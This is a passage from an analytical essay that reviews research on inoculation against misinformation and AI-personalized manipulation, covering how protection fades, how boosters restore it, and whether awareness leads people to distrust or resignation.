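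Companies choose the defaults, and their interests may conflict with their users'. Almuhimedi's participants used an Android permission manager that Google removed from later versions without an official explanation. The researchers suggest that Google's advertising business may have played a part, though they also mention usability concerns. A rule requiring protective defaults would be more dependable than a company's goodwill, but it would not stop criminals from using information that is already public.

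What the default restricts also matters. Opting out of training stops a company from using a chat to build future models, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from making inferences about the user during the conversation. A limit on memory would help more against manipulation over weeks or months, because the chatbot could not build a profile across conversations. Users may resist such a limit. Seven of the ten students preferred to keep memory on, and only two ever turned it off. However, the simulated chatbot kept only the latest message when its memory was off, so the students lost more by turning it off than users would lose under a limit on memory between conversations.

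Training can still help where no protective default applies, such as in a public post or an unfamiliar chatbot. But the 28% success rate in *Beyond PII* suggests that people need software to find the clues, and the panel study suggests that they will protect little beyond what the software finds.

A demonstration could use both approaches by having people change their settings before they leave. They could turn off a chatbot's memory, delete old conversations and block location access for apps that don't need it. Each step takes a minute or two and keeps working after people have forgotten why they took it.

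## How fast protection fades and what restores it

Most of what a demonstration teaches helps people only while they remember it, though blocked permissions protect even those who have forgotten about them. Reviewers disagree about how long the effects of inoculation last. According to the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, they last at least a week, and three months or more if people get brief reminders. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, found that effects did not last well unless people repeated the training and took regular tests, perhaps indefinitely. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites one effect that fell from d = 0.95 to 0.28 within a week.

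Sagarin's students still resisted misleading ads after a few days, and ShieldUp! players still recognized more scams after three weeks. But a single follow-up test can't show how fast protection fades or what would restore it.

### Five experiments lasting up to a month

Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) studied how fast protection fades and what restores it in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans and registered their hypotheses in advance. They measured the effects of a text, a game and a video immediately after the treatment and again about 10 and 30 days later.

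In the text experiment, 1,825 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Just before giving a second estimate, they read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Among people tested on the first day, the average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% for those who had not read an inoculation message and rose from 84.7% to 92.1% for those who had just read one.

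It rose because the message both refuted the petition and described the scientific consensus, which participants were asked about. Some of what people lost over the following month was therefore probably their memory of a fact rather than their ability to resist a misleading argument.

The game was *Bad News*, and 674 people, including a comparison group that did not play, rated the reliability of posts that used misinformation techniques. The main score left out honest posts, so it can't distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion. The last three experiments used the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial, mostly in a 30-second version, and measured how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones.

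| Treatment | Same day (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the inoculation text would do better than a randomly chosen untreated person about 70% of the time on the first day and about 58% on day 29.

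The game's protection seems to have faded faster than the text's, but the evidence is weak. Dropouts left an average of 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The plausible range for the game's effect at nine days runs from just below zero to 0.50, which includes the text's 0.38.

Even if the difference is real, it may come from how specific the lessons were more than from the format. The text prepared people for one petition, while the game taught six techniques that could appear in posts on any subject. Maertens and colleagues suspect that specific lessons are easier to remember and to connect with an attack. They also cite a study by Basol and colleagues in which both the text and the game taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster.

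On the first day, the text and the game had roughly similar effects, while the video's effect was less than half as large. These sizes are only loosely comparable because the three experiments used different outcome measures. In *New research reveals psychological booster shots can strengthen resistance* (2025), a University of Oxford press release about the experiments, co-author Stephan Lewandowsky calls the effects "nearly the same" for videos, games and text, though that description fits the video less well.

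### How a test can keep the effect alive

Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that video-based inoculation can remain effective for a month. But in the discussion, they write that the video's effect lost significance within the first two weeks unless people got a booster, a later, shorter treatment meant to restore a fading effect.

The difference comes from how they tested people. In the third experiment, each participant rated posts only once, either right after the video or two weeks later. In the fifth, everyone rated ten posts right after the video and another set on day 29. The first set let them practice what they had just learned, and Maertens and colleagues count this kind of quiz as a booster. The 0.23 at 29 days therefore describes people who watched a video and then practiced. Someone who sees the video as an advertisement normally gets no practice, so the less favorable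 statement in the discussion is the better guide to how the video would affect them.

Earlier experiments suggest the same. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports three small experiments, with 151, 194 and 170 people, in which participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarizes the results: the game's benefit wore off within two months without testing in between, but lasted three months when players took repeated tests. Familiarity with the test is probably not the main reason the benefit lasted longer, because repeated testing made little difference to people in the comparison groups.

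### The shape of forgetting

The text results allow a rough estimate of how fast protection fades. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day:

d(t) = d(0) × e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of days since the treatment and k is the rate of decay. The effect was 0.739 on the first day and 0.384 on day 8, which gives:

k = ln(0.739 / 0.384) / 8 ≈ 0.082 per day

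half-life = ln(2) / k ≈ 8.5 days

At that rate, the effect on day 29 would be 0.739 × e^(−0.082 × 29), or about 0.07. The measured effect was 0.28, four times as large. Between day 8 and day 29, the effect shrank slowly, with a half-life of about 47 days. People seem to lose a large part of the protection in the first week or so and then keep much of the rest for several weeks.

This calculation relies on only three points, each from a different group of people to avoid the boosting effect of repeated tests. Each point has a wide margin of error. If the true effect on day 8 was 0.56, the top of its plausible range, a constant rate of decay would predict 0.27 on day 29, almost exactly what the researchers found. Nearly half the people due to return after a month did not. Those who came back may have been more conscientious and remembered more, in which case the real decline was steeper.

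Maertens and colleagues take the early decline as evidence against the older idea that inoculation needs time to take effect. This conclusion may be too broad. McGuire expected a delay to help against new objections, but participants in the text experiment faced the petition that their message had already refuted, so they had little need for time to find their own arguments. A delay might still help someone facing a message that the inoculation didn't cover.

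One of the paper's reviewers objected to calling a month "long-term" and to comparing such short-lived protection to vaccination. In the *Peer Review File*, Maertens and colleagues reply that memory researchers call anything longer than a few seconds long-term. They kept the title but added a passage acknowledging that psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. They predict that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, but this remains untested, since no participant in their five experiments received more than one planned booster.

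### What a booster should contain

Maertens added memory to McGuire's motivational account of resistance in his doctoral dissertation, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). In his memory-motivation model, feeling threatened motivates people to pay attention to the lesson, which helps them remember it. How long they resist depends mainly on how much of the lesson they still remember. If the model is right, a booster should repeat the lesson, and a second warning without the lesson should do little.

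The fifth experiment tested this. Nine days after the first video, participants watched a second one. Some saw the same video again, which contained both a warning and an explanation. Others saw a threat video, which used emotional music and warned of manipulation but explained nothing. A third group saw a memory video, which explained the technique again without the music or warnings. The rest saw an unrelated video. On day 29, 2,220 people rated posts, took a quiz about the original video and said how motivated they were to resist manipulation.

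| Second video | Protection on day 29, compared with untreated people (d) | Gain in memory, compared with no booster (d) | Gain in motivation, compared with no booster (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (no booster) | 0.23 | – | – |
| Threat video | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Memory video | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The memory video fully restored the effect, and the published figures suggest that its advantage over no booster is unlikely to be due to chance. The threat video added almost nothing. None of the gains in motivation was statistically significant.

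However, the original video hardly improved protection, even though it also repeated the explanation and improved memory at least as much as the memory video did. Remembering the lesson is therefore not enough to explain the result. One possible reason is that the memory quiz asked about details such as which example the video had used. Watching it twice would help people remember those details without necessarily helping them judge a new post. People may also have paid less attention to a video they had already seen.

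Boosters had weaker effects in the other experiments. Reading the climate message a second time raised the effect on day 29 from 0.28 to 0.48, but not quite to a statistically significant degree. For *Bad News*, the researchers built a five-minute version in which players used three techniques of their choice in a new scenario. It clearly improved players' memory of the original game, but a month after the first session, the groups still did not differ significantly in how they rated misinformation. The paper's claim that boosters "consistently" restored the effects is therefore too strong.

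These results are discouraging for demonstrations that rely on shock. Krietzberg left CivAI's session shaken but had learned no new facts. In the memory-motivation model, shock helps mainly by making people pay attention to the explanation that follows, so its value depends on how good that explanation is. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the threat video could ever have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through.

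The threat video was also much milder than a personal demonstration. A few seconds of ominous music may fade from memory faster than an email that implicates a real co-worker in an invented court case. But even people who remember that email vividly may forget how to check the next one.

A follow-up session should therefore spend little time frightening people again. About ten days after the demonstration, the organizer could send participants one manipulative message and one honest one, ask which is which, and then explain the answer. This would combine the quiz that seems to have sustained the video's effect with the explanation that restored it. Participants' answers about the honest message would also show whether they were becoming too suspicious.

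### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

A field study on Instagram seems to contradict all of this. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report that a 19-second video produced a large benefit that had not faded after five months.

The video warned about emotional manipulation and used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. It ran as an advertisement and reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, the researchers polled users on which technique another invented headline used. They polled users again after five months.

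| Group | Correct within ten days | Correct after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Watched at least half the video | 59.6% of 403 people | 66.4% of 244 people |
| Comparison group | 38.2% of 403 people | 44.0% of 432 people |

The gap was about 21 percentage points in the first poll and 22 in the second. In the YouTube trial, the gain was only about 5 points after less than a day.

The two Instagram groups differed in more than whether they had seen the video. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers put users born in April, July or October in the comparison group. Birth month would have been a reasonable substitute for random assignment if they had polled everyone who was shown the video, but they polled only the 12% who had watched at least half of it. People who keep watching an advertisement about manipulation may already be more interested in manipulation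 or better at spotting it.

The viewers seem to have been unusually engaged. They answered the poll at a rate of 0.85%, compared with 0.34% in the comparison group, and were about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the clicks as evidence that the video made people seek information. But people who watch advertisements for longer may also click on them more.

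The stable gap after five months is consistent with this explanation, because memory fades but a difference between the kinds of people in each group would not. The second poll probably reached mostly different people from the first, so it does not show that anyone who answered correctly in February could still do so in July. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that more motivated viewers may have been more likely to answer the second poll. They suggest that a short lesson on a single technique may be easy to remember, which would fit the memory-motivation model.

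The poll also asked users only to label one headline as either fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the first poll, more than 60% of the comparison group chose the wrong label, which is worse than random guessing. Something about the wrong label must have attracted them, perhaps the word "false." Viewers who remembered that the video was about frightening headlines could have picked the right label without getting better at spotting manipulation on their own. The poll included no honest headline and did not ask whether people believed what they read.

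Even if the video caused the whole 21-point gap among those who watched half of it, the average gain across everyone it reached would be only about 2.6 points, assuming the other 88% learned nothing. At $8.25 per thousand showings, this could still be a good use of public money. To find out how much of the gap the video caused, the researchers could show the comparison group an unrelated video of the same length and poll only those who watched half of it.

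The *Bad News* experiments with repeated tests stopped at three months, and only the Instagram study measured effects later than that. Organizers can't safely rely on the Instagram study to predict what participants will remember six months after a demonstration.

### When the attack changes

A lesson can also fail because it doesn't fit the next attack, even if people remember it well. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested this with astroturfing, the faking of public support for an opinion. They showed 2,353 people news items with invented user comments that favored Russia's position.

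EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project, describes the study's design. The news items covered the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, the 2016 American election and the use of poison gas in Syria. The researchers used the project's material to write two comments for each item that cast doubt on Russian or Syrian involvement. Beforehand, some participants got only a warning, some read refutations of arguments the comments did not use, and some read refutations of the arguments the comments used.

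The comments shifted people's opinions and made them less certain. Only refuting the same arguments the comments used gave clear protection, which had disappeared after two weeks. A second paper by Zerback and Töpfl, described in the University of Passau's *New article published*, measured what readers believed the public thought. A few comments distorted that impression, and again only refuting the same arguments helped, but the effect was brief.

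The text experiment by Maertens and colleagues also refuted the specific claim that participants later saw, but its effect was still detectable after a month. The difference may come from what the experiments measured, since people may find it easier to remember roughly how many scientists agree than to keep discounting an argument about who poisoned a spy.

Zerback and colleagues conclude that campaigns should be continuous and should address specific issues. The advice to run campaigns continuously applies equally well to AI-personalized manipulation, but addressing specific issues is almost impossible when nobody can predict the message. Technique training avoids this problem, but the game and video that taught techniques lost their measurable effect within two weeks when people had no booster or practice. Technique training may therefore need the most frequent reminders, even though it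 best suits unpredictable messages.

Those reminders need new examples. In Wang and colleagues' simulated feed, the emotional-language video no longer reduced engagement when posts also used other techniques. Someone who attended a demonstration in spring may remember in autumn that a dangerous message looks like a subpoena, but not suspect a chatbot that has been agreeing with her for several weeks. A reminder that repeats the subpoena example may reinforce the wrong warning sign. A better reminder would apply the same questions, such as who benefits if she agrees and how she could check the sender, to an unfamiliar kind of message.

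## Whether awareness turns into distrust or resignation

Someone who is reminded every few weeks that AI systems can manipulate her may become distrustful and start rejecting honest messages, such as her doctor's emails, along with the scams. She may also become resigned. If she decides that these systems already know everything about her, she may stop bothering with privacy settings and other precautions that would work, and go on clicking and confiding as before. People call both reactions cynicism, but they lead to opposite mistakes. Telling her that most of her messages are honest might ease her distrust, but it would not persuade her that precautions are worth the trouble.

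Researchers know much more about distrust than about resignation, mainly from studies of news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203 of them, people erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news, though the difference was usually slight. Training that makes people more suspicious in general therefore worsens an error they already tend to make.

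### Do inoculation games breed distrust?

In March 2022, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of inoculation games and found 41 candidates. Only five met their criteria, which included ratings of both true and false news and access to the raw data. In some of these studies, the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them at all.

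The reanalysis measured discernment as how often a person would rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 50%. In a 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues, discernment rose from 73% to 75% among people who played *Bad News*, a change small enough to be chance, while their suspicion clearly increased.

The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show a clear gain in discernment, from 88% to 91%. But it included only two true headlines, both about widely covered events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game. Suppose the game makes someone one point more suspicious of anything she isn't sure about. Her rating of an invented headline drops from 4 to 3 on the seven-point scale, while her rating of a true headline about an event she already knows stays at 7. The gap between her ratings widens, although she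 has become no better at judging unfamiliar headlines.

Simchon and colleagues analyzed 33 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a single statistical model to all of the experiments, which makes small gains easier to detect than testing each study separately and may explain part of the disagreement about discernment. Discernment rose at least slightly in all eight groups of players that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, but five of the gains were not statistically significant. In the experiment with the largest gain (d = 0.59), the comparison group improved almost as much (d = 0.46), probably because the later headlines were easier.

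The choice of experiments and headlines probably matters more than statistical power in explaining why Simchon and colleagues found no increase in suspicion. A larger sample should have made the increase easier to see, because suspicion rose more than discernment did in seven of the eight groups. Simchon and colleagues included videos as well as games, and Stafford points out that all their data came from the research group's own studies. He praises the meta-analysis for its open data and preregistration. But pooling 33 studies would not remove any flaw they share, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot.

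*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a meta-analysis of similar size with conflicting results. It also uses signal detection theory, so the results can't differ simply because only one analysis separated discernment from suspicion.

| Analysis | Evidence | Discernment | General suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | No gain with comparable headlines | Increased |
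| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments, 37,025 people, games and videos | Improved | No increase |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 experiments, 30,530 people, many kinds of training | No gain from inoculation | Increased |

In the rival meta-analysis, paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them more suspicious. People may therefore be able to tell true from false better than they usually bother to, and a lesson on manipulation techniques would not necessarily motivate them to try.

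*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found higher belief in real news after inoculation. However, Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the studies the meta-analysis shares with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, it too found mostly negative effects on the credibility of real news.

Researchers outside the group that developed *Bad News* have also tested the game. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four replications of Basol's experiment, run by teams of psychology students with 353 participants in total. The teams used eight true tweets instead of three. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets (d = 0.58) and in true ones almost as much (d = 0.51), and players did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones. Some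 suspicion was reasonable because three-quarters of the tweets were false, but people who played Tetris saw the same mixture and did not become nearly as suspicious as those who played *Bad News*.

Seabrooke and colleagues followed up the most impressive result for the game, an experiment with 1,002 people in India in which discernment rose by d = 0.45. Everyone in that experiment had rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterward, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues had 150 Indian participants rate the same headlines, but gave half of them the two sets in reverse order. Neither discernment (d = 0.04) nor suspicion (d = 0.10) changed significantly. Headline order does not fully explain the earlier result, though, because even participants who saw the original order showed no gain in discernment.

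The games probably improve discernment only a little, if at all, while their effect on suspicion varies from study to study. This is not surprising, because *Bad News* teaches people to spot misinformation but teaches little about recognizing reliable news. Seabrooke and colleagues add that the six techniques in the game may not be reliable signs of fake news. Polarization is one of them, for example, but respectable newspapers also published highly polarized coverage of COVID-19.

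### Warnings that spill over

Warnings can make people doubt true information even without a game. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage about misinformation, depending on the group. A comparison group saw none of these. All 6,127 participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims.

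In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on the rating scale, and four lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The results in Poland were similar, but in Hong Kong none of the effects was statistically significant. Belief in false claims often fell more than belief in true ones, which could have improved discernment, but only the fact-checks in the United States clearly improved it. One version of the news coverage made discernment worse in Poland.

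Hoes and colleagues designed three of the versions to avoid this side effect. One told readers that misinformation is less common and less influential than people often suggest. It raised doubt about true claims roughly as much as coverage without this reassurance (0.13 points in both cases in the United States). More than a third of participants failed a check on what they had read, but the reassurance worked no better among those who passed. A presenter who spends an hour on manipulation may not restore people's trust by adding at the end that most messages are honest.

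A follow-up survey in the United States found that all the effects had disappeared after a week. It is reassuring that a single warning did no lasting harm, but its benefit faded too. If boosters renew people's resistance, they may also renew their suspicion. However, ShieldUp! players lost their extra suspicion within three weeks but kept their ability to spot scams, so the two effects can fade at different rates.

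A warning about deepfakes can harm people who never see one. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments in which they told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help people identify manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to believe that the videos they watched were fake, including real ones. Ternovski and colleagues warn that a politician could exploit this by dismissing genuine footage.

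A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun is more optimistic. The researcher's own study found that a text and an interactive game each improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The study used inoculation, which may teach people more than a warning does. But the improvement is useful only if people still recognize real videos as real.

The same problem is harder to notice with AI-personalized messages because they are more private. If a viewer wrongly rejects a real video, journalists can publish evidence that it is authentic. But if a patient ignores a genuine reminder from her clinic because it mentioned her illness and sounded too friendly, nobody is likely to notice.

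### A playbook and a reminder

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about manipulation techniques without making them cynical. They used a language model and human coders to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Their "playbook" sorts the strategies into 13 groups and describes how common each is and which tend to occur together. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appear in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories often appear with fear and fabricated information.

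These percentages describe misinformation, but honest people also cite experts and appeal to emotion. A strategy helps to identify false claims only if it is more common in them than in true ones:

odds of being false after noticing the strategy = odds before × (share of false claims that use it ÷ share of true claims that use it)

If 60% of true claims appealed to authority, compared with 65% of false ones, noticing the appeal would raise the odds that a claim is false by only about 8% (0.65 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.08). Someone who treated the appeal as proof that a claim is false would reject most of the true claims she read.

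To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added a short reminder that a claim can use these strategies and still be true. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 749 American adults, randomly assigned to five groups. The groups got the playbook with the reminder, the playbook alone, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or no briefing. People who got the playbook also practiced identifying strategies in three claims. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and a language model had written the 13 false ones.

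Discernment here is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. With the playbook and the reminder, this gap was 0.23 points larger than with no briefing (d = 0.15), but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about topics people called unfamiliar (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 points on familiar ones. This pattern makes sense because people who already know the facts have little use for clues in the wording. It is also encouraging for defending against AI-personalized manipulation, since a message written for one person will often contain claims that person has never seen.

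Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, which shows no sign of a loss. However, the formal test ruled out only changes larger than 0.3 standard deviations, which is twice the average gain in discernment.

The result for unfamiliar claims is less certain. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have affected which topics they called unfamiliar. Of the people who started a playbook briefing, 85% finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues did not test how long the gain lasted. The experiment also did not show that people need the reminder, because those who got the playbook without it didn't lose belief in true claims either.

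The best evidence for the reminder comes from language models. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to two models, which rated claims while role-playing American adults. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on claims about which it reported having no factual knowledge. Its discernment gap was 0.88 points without a briefing, 0.44 with the playbook alone, and 1.96 with the playbook and reminder. The drop with the playbook alone came entirely from true claims, whose average rating fell from 5.26 to 4.82. The playbook improved the judgment of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini even without the reminder.

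The danger is that people, like Gemini, may learn what manipulation sounds like and then distrust honest messages that sound similar. But models playing people can respond very differently from real people. Across all claims, the full briefing improved GPT-4o-mini's discernment by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain in people.

A list of effective manipulation strategies is also useful to manipulators. Guo and colleagues tested this by having a language model write 2,000 false claims, some with knowledge from the playbook and some without. Simulated readers rated the believability of the claims written without it at an average of 2.68 out of 7, compared with 2.94 for the most believable group written with it. When the simulated readers got the full briefing, their ratings fell by an average of 0.60 points. The most believable group then scored 0.32 points lower than the claims written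 without the playbook had scored before the briefing.

In this test, the defensive benefit outweighed the help to the attacker. However, every claim was false, so a reader who distrusted everything would have done just as well. The test also assumed that every reader had studied the briefing, but a real attacker would reach many people who had not. Guo and colleagues share their prompts and the 2,000 claims only on request.

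### Giving up on protection

Fewer experiments have studied resignation, although it may be the more natural response to an AI-built profile. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance by giving data collection harmless-sounding names and hiding its details in legal jargon. On this account, someone who clicks "accept" without reading may care about her privacy but see no realistic alternative.

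In a 2015 survey of 1,506 Americans by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58% said both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. People who knew more about how marketers use personal information were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for their data, which is the opposite of what one would expect if knowledge made people careful.

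Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) introduced the related idea of privacy cynicism in *Privacy Cynicism: A New Approach to the Privacy Paradox*. They describe it as a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust that makes people feel that protecting their privacy is pointless. They also think it helps people cope. For example, someone who depends on an app he distrusts may feel less uneasy about using it if he believes nothing he does would help.

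The two accounts can both be true of the same person, but they lead to different expectations about demonstrations. If people give up because they see no effective way to protect themselves, showing them a method that works should help. If believing they can't protect themselves mainly excuses them from an inconvenience, they may find a reason to dismiss the new method too.

Surveys link exhaustion and cynicism about privacy to weaker efforts to protect it. Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The Role of Privacy Fatigue in Online Privacy Behavior*, surveyed 324 internet users and found that these feelings predicted privacy behavior better than concern about privacy did. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the feelings or the behavior came first. People may stop protecting themselves because they feel it is futile, or they may decide it is futile because they have already stopped.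 A data breach or confusing privacy controls could also cause both the feelings and the behavior.

It is equally unclear whether seeing a profile causes resignation, because the profile studies described earlier did not compare resignation in people who saw a profile and people who did not. Their measures of concern don't settle the question, since people can become less concerned for different reasons. Many people who became less concerned after seeing their Google data said the labels were too generic to worry about, but someone who had decided that resistance was useless might also have reported less concern. To distinguish reassurance from resignation, researchers would have to ask whether people still think protective measures work, and then observe whether they use them.

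The Android study offers some indirect evidence that disturbing information can lead to action. Most participants blocked more permissions once its alerts began, which they could do with a tool on the same phone. The study had no group that got the alerts without the tool, so it can't show that the tool prevented resignation, but it does show that frequent evidence of tracking doesn't always lead to resignation.

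### Saying too little and feeling too safe

People who take a warning seriously can also become too cautious. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid harmless or valuable activities because someone might be watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began reporting Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Visits dropped suddenly. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of those who stayed away probably gave up useful information for very little protection. The study tracked only total visits, so it can't show who stayed away or why.

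A demonstration could have a similar effect on what people ask a chatbot. Someone who learns that a model can infer depression from her messages might stop describing her symptoms, even though the answers had been helping her. A study that measured only how much people disclosed would count this as a success. A better measure would distinguish withholding details the chatbot didn't need, such as her employer's name, from going without help altogether. She might also ask a doctor instead, which would protect her from the chatbot without leaving her to handle the problem alone.

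Overconfidence is the opposite error. In *Overconfidence in News Judgments Is Associated with False News Susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) found that about three in four Americans overestimated their ability, relative to other people, to tell real headlines from false ones. Overconfident people were also more likely to visit unreliable news sites. Their confidence may not have caused this, but a demonstration that makes people more confident without improving their judgment is unlikely to help them.

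Training can turn awareness into distrust. In Basol's experiment, *Bad News* players became more confident in their ratings, but only if those ratings had moved in the right direction. The test counted only false headlines, so someone who had come to doubt everything would also have moved in the right direction. The reanalysis found no reliable gain in the same players' discernment. They may have become more confident because they had become more suspicious. If so, a test that included true headlines would have shown them their mistakes.

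Overconfidence and distrust can therefore occur together. A person may reject a genuine message from her bank, feel pleased at spotting what she thinks is a scam, and never learn that she was wrong. By contrast, someone who falls for a real scam usually finds out eventually.

### Designing against both failures

Practice on both honest and manipulative examples, with feedback on each, seems to be the best protection against distrust. Sagarin's training used both kinds of ad and made the honest ones more persuasive. Seabrooke and colleagues summarize a 2024 experiment by Leder and colleagues, with 2,558 people, in which some *Bad News* players also completed feedback exercises. Suspicion rose by d = 0.16 among those who did the exercises and by 0.35 among those who only played the game. Discernment hardly improved (0.06), so the feedback seems to have helped mainly by limiting suspicion.

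A demonstration should personalize its genuine messages as well as its deceptive ones. If every message that mentions someone's job or illness is deceptive, participants will reasonably learn to treat personal details as a sign of danger. Showing a real appointment reminder beside a fake one would teach them that they can't tell the two apart by how well each fits them. Guo and colleagues' reminder states the same point and takes only a few seconds to give, so it is worth including even though the evidence that people need it is weak.

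Giving people something effective to do helps with both distrust and resignation. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) reviewed research on frightening health messages and found that strong ones changed behavior most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective about the danger. When strong messages failed to convince people of this, people were most likely to react defensively, for instance by denying the problem. Showing people a frightening profile with no advice afterward resembles these less successful messages.

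Checking a message also makes suspicion much less costly. Suppose that 5 of every 100 tailored messages someone receives are scams, and that each costs her $200 if she believes it. Wrongly rejecting an honest message costs her $20 on average, and checking the sender takes $2 worth of her time:

| What she does with all 100 messages | Cost |
|---|---|
| Believes them | 5 × $200 = $1,000 |
| Rejects them | 95 × $20 = $1,900 |
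| Checks them | 100 × $2 = $200 |

The amounts are invented, and the example assumes that checking always gives the right answer. But it shows that general suspicion can cost more than gullibility, and that suspicion leading to a quick phone call can cost less than either. Advice from a chatbot is harder to check because she already knows who sent it, so she would have to compare it with another source or ask someone who has no stake in her decision.

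The case against exaggerating AI's power rests mostly on reasoning. If a presenter implies that AI can infer anything and persuade anyone, the audience could reasonably conclude that changing a privacy setting is pointless. The evidence doesn't support such a claim, since personal data has added less than half a point to political persuasion and models often guess people's traits wrongly. But in Hoes and colleagues' experiment, reassuring people about the size of the threat did not increase trust, and people who see a model's mistakes may decide that they have nothing to fear. A presenter could show a participant one accurate inference about her, have her delete or change the post that revealed it, and run the model again. If the inference disappears, she has seen that protection can work. If it doesn't, the presenter should show her which clues remain and tell her plainly what she can't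 hide.
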